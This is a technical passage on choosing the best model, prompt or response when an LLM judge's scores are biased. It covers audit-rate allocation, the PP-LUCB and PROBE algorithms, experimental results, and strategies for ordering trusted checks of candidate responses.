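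The method returns the wrong option with probability at most δ for any audit probabilities above a fixed minimum. The choice of probabilities affects only how much of the budget the method uses. For a given average audit rate, the variance is smallest when the audit probability π is proportional to the judge's root-mean-square error on that kind of case. If the mean squared error is 0.25 on one half of the cases and 0.05 on the other, the first half should get √5, or about 2.2, times as many audits as the second.

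In Ao and colleagues' simulation of this example, the algorithm cost 21.2% less than uniform audits when it knew the two error levels and 7.8% less when it had to learn them. The formula predicts a fall in variance of only about 13%, so part of the 21.2% may be due to chance. In another simulation, where the judge's score was a better predictor of its error, targeted audits cut costs by roughly half.

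The best-known result is on support tickets, where three combinations of model and prompt assigned a priority to every ticket. PP-LUCB picked the best combination in all 40 trials while auditing 10% of cases. The reported 90% reduction in audit costs comes from this result and is relative to auditing every case.

The result is less impressive for two reasons. First, all three combinations were about 85% accurate, and the best one won because the quality measure subtracts a penalty for long outputs. Counting output tokens requires no audit, so the trials hardly tested whether audits can correct a judge's accuracy estimates. Second, the runs were too short for the guarantee. By the published formulas, even 200 cases per option at a 10% audit rate give intervals of at least ±0.44, while the gap between the top two options was 0.17. If the experiment used those intervals, each run must have reached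 its limit of 200 rounds and returned the current leader without certifying it.

PP-LUCB did worse on harder problems. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preference labels, it identified the best of six models in only 32% of 40 trials. More audits helped but didn't make the selection reliable. In a service-design task where the top two groups of configurations differed by about 0.015, PP-LUCB chose from the best group 75% of the time at the lowest audit rate, 6%.

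Ao and colleagues later confirmed how slowly the intervals shrink. In a November 2026 experiment with four configurations, the true values stayed inside the intervals in all 1,000 runs, but none stopped within 2,000 rounds. The width of the part of the interval that covers the audits is roughly inversely proportional to the minimum audit probability, so a minimum of 10% makes that part about ten times as wide as full auditing would. A designer who audits less often may therefore have to judge many more cases before the method can stop with a guarantee.

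### One audit for several options

The November 2026 version also covers audits that apply to more than one option. For example, a correct label for a customer's query shows which of four classifiers got it right. Suppose the designer needs one audited case for each of two options, and each run uses 1 unit of the budget and each label uses 20. Auditing separate cases uses 2 × (1 + 20) = 42 units, while running both options on the same case and obtaining one label uses 2 + 20 = 22.

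Ao and colleagues tested this on 385 queries to a bank, using four classifiers, each a different combination of model and prompt. All four gave the same answer on 338 of the queries. Labeling those queries can't change the comparison, because the classifiers are either all right or all wrong, so only the other 47 are worth labeling. To find a classifier within one percentage point of the best, random labeling needed 222 labels on average. Labeling only disputed queries needed 28, and a version that also learned which disputes mattered most needed 24. Almost all of the reduction came from skipping the queries on which the classifiers agreed, which requires no estimate of the judge's reliability.

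They also propose an algorithm that plans which options to run together and when to get a label. It relies on a finite list of possible probability models that includes the true one. In one simulation with a 5% error target, it used 4,585 units, while a simpler rule that always ran every option used 4,316. The algorithm used fewer units than the simpler rule only at much stricter targets.

### Using a miscalibrated judge to reduce noise

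*Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents PROBE, an algorithm that takes a trusted measurement of every case it samples and uses the judge to reduce the number of cases it needs. It never treats the judge's average score as a measure of quality, so a constant bias toward an option does no harm.

Before the search begins, the designer runs the judge on a large set of past cases to find its average score m for each option. During the search, every trusted measurement Y comes with a judge score F for the same case, and PROBE averages

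Y − β·(F − m)

The term in parentheses averages zero, so the result still averages true quality, whatever the value of β. If Y and F both have variance 1 and correlation ρ, the variance of the adjusted measurement is 1 + β² − 2ρβ. This is lowest at β = ρ, where it equals

1 − ρ²

The judge's score indicates whether a case was unusually easy or hard for that option, and subtracting this effect removes some of the random variation from which cases were sampled. If the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the trusted measurements is 0.8, the variance falls to 36% of its original value, so the search needs 64% fewer trusted measurements. With ρ = 0.5, it needs 25% fewer. The correlation has to hold among cases handled by the same option. A judge whose scores depend only on which model handled the case does not reduce the variance.

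PROBE has to estimate ρ from trusted measurements, which it is designed to use sparingly. An overestimate of ρ would make the results look more precise than they are and could end the search too soon. PROBE therefore uses an upper bound on the remaining variance and plans each round using the bound from the previous one. Ma and colleagues prove that this keeps the error probability below δ and requires only a constant factor more measurements than if ρ were known, plus some initial calibration measurements. The proof assumes normally distributed measurements. In a replay of auto-loan pricing data, using judge scores reduced the number of measurements by up to 61%.

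The main practical risk is that m, the measured average of the judge's scores, is out of date. If the true average has moved by 0.05 since the designer measured it, the adjusted measurements are off by 0.05β. Changing the judge or the mix of cases can shift the average, and the shift may differ between options, which can bring back the kind of bias the method was meant to avoid.

### When each candidate is a single response

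PP-LUCB and PROBE estimate averages over many cases. Prompts and models have such averages, and so does the opening of a solution, because the model can complete it many times. A finished response to one question has no such average, and one run of a test suite or proof checker settles whether it is correct. Unchecked responses keep their biased scores, so the problem is deciding which responses to check first.

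A designer can address this by stopping the schedule early and checking the finalists with a trusted evaluation. In World 1, with six weak candidates and 96 ratings, sequential halving returns A about 29% of the time. Its last round spends 32 ratings on A and B, which mostly confirms the judge's mistake. If the designer skips that round and checks both finalists for 20 units each, the total rises from 96 to 104 units, and the system returns A about 97% of the time. In the other 3% of runs, bad luck eliminates A in an earlier round.

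With pass-or-fail checks, the system should first check the responses with the highest chance of passing per unit of budget used. Suppose response 1 passes with probability p₁ and checking it uses c₁ of the budget, and likewise for response 2. Checking 1 first uses c₁ + (1 − p₁)·c₂ on average, because the second check happens only if the first fails. Checking 2 first uses c₂ + (1 − p₂)·c₁. The first order uses less when p₁/c₁ is larger than p₂/c₂. If all checks use the same amount and higher scores mean a higher chance of being correct, the system should check responses from the highest score to the lowest.

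Checking a short list of high-scoring responses is enough to deal with rare responses that the scorer overrates. In the earlier example, 1% of responses were correct and another 1% were worthless but scored higher. The table adds the option of checking the five highest-scoring responses.

| Responses started | Success with no checks | Success with five checks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 25% | 47% |
| 200 | 12% | 82% |

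With five trusted checks, the system fails only if the pool has no correct response or has at least five worthless ones that the scorer rates highly. Each additional check allows roughly 100 more candidates before worthless ones take up all the checks, so trusted checks can make a large pool worthwhile again.

If quality varies by degrees and the designer has a bias bound L, the bound also provides a rule for when to stop checking. An unchecked response with score s has a true quality of at most s + L. The system checks responses from the highest limit to the lowest and stops when no remaining limit exceeds the best quality it has found. In World 1, with L = 0.08, it first checks B and finds 0.70. A could be as good as 0.83, so it checks A and finds 0.80. The weak candidates score 0.50 and can't be better than 0.58, so it stops and returns A. This procedure never checks a response whose limit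 is below the best true quality in the pool.

### Looking beyond the top scores

When each response has its own bias bound, a lower-scoring response can move up the order in which the system checks them. A response with a score of 0.85 and a bound of 0.03 has a quality of at most 0.88. One with a score of 0.80 and a bound of 0.15 could have a quality as high as 0.95, so the system should check it first. *Ask the Right Comparison* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of finding the top k candidates from a biased judge's pairwise comparisons.

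Checking the highest-scoring solutions also works badly when they all make the same mistake. Of the 128 solutions to the tournament problem, 67 gave the answer 576 and 45 gave the correct answer, 1/576. If the judge rated the wrong group slightly higher, even the top fifty solutions would all give 576. One failed check is enough to show that all 67 are wrong, so the system should group solutions by final answer and check one from each group. If it starts with the largest groups, it finds the correct answer on the second check.

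For proofs and programs, which have no short final answer to compare, the designer can group responses by approach. Suppose the favored approach is right 60% of the time and all responses that use it succeed or fail together. Checking five of those responses finds a correct one only 60% of the time. Checking one of them and one response from an independent approach that is right 30% of the time finds a correct one 72% of the time.

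The highest-scoring responses can also be correct less often than ordinary ones, as Gui and colleagues found for some reward models on programming tasks. If the calibration set shows this pattern, the designer should rank responses by how often responses with the same score were correct in that set. If there is too little data to tell, the system can spend some of its checks on random responses from the rest of the pool. Suppose it can run ten checks and 10% of ordinary responses are correct. On most questions, each top-scoring response has a 60% chance of being correct, but on a few questions all of them are wrong.

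| Top scores checked | Random responses checked | Success when top scores are reliable | Success when top scores are all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | over 99.9% | 0% |
| 8 | 2 | over 99.9% | 19% |
| 5 | 5 | 99.4% | 41% |
| 0 | 10 | 65% | 65% |

An even split beats checking only the top scores if the scorer fails in this way on more than about 1.4% of questions. The figures assume that responses to a question succeed or fail independently. When the top-scoring responses share an approach, later checks of that group are worth even less, which strengthens the case for checking some other responses.

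Random checks help only if the schedule keeps some low-scoring responses or can finish a few that it dropped. The designer can use the same results in the audit of pruned candidates if the system records how it chose each response to check.
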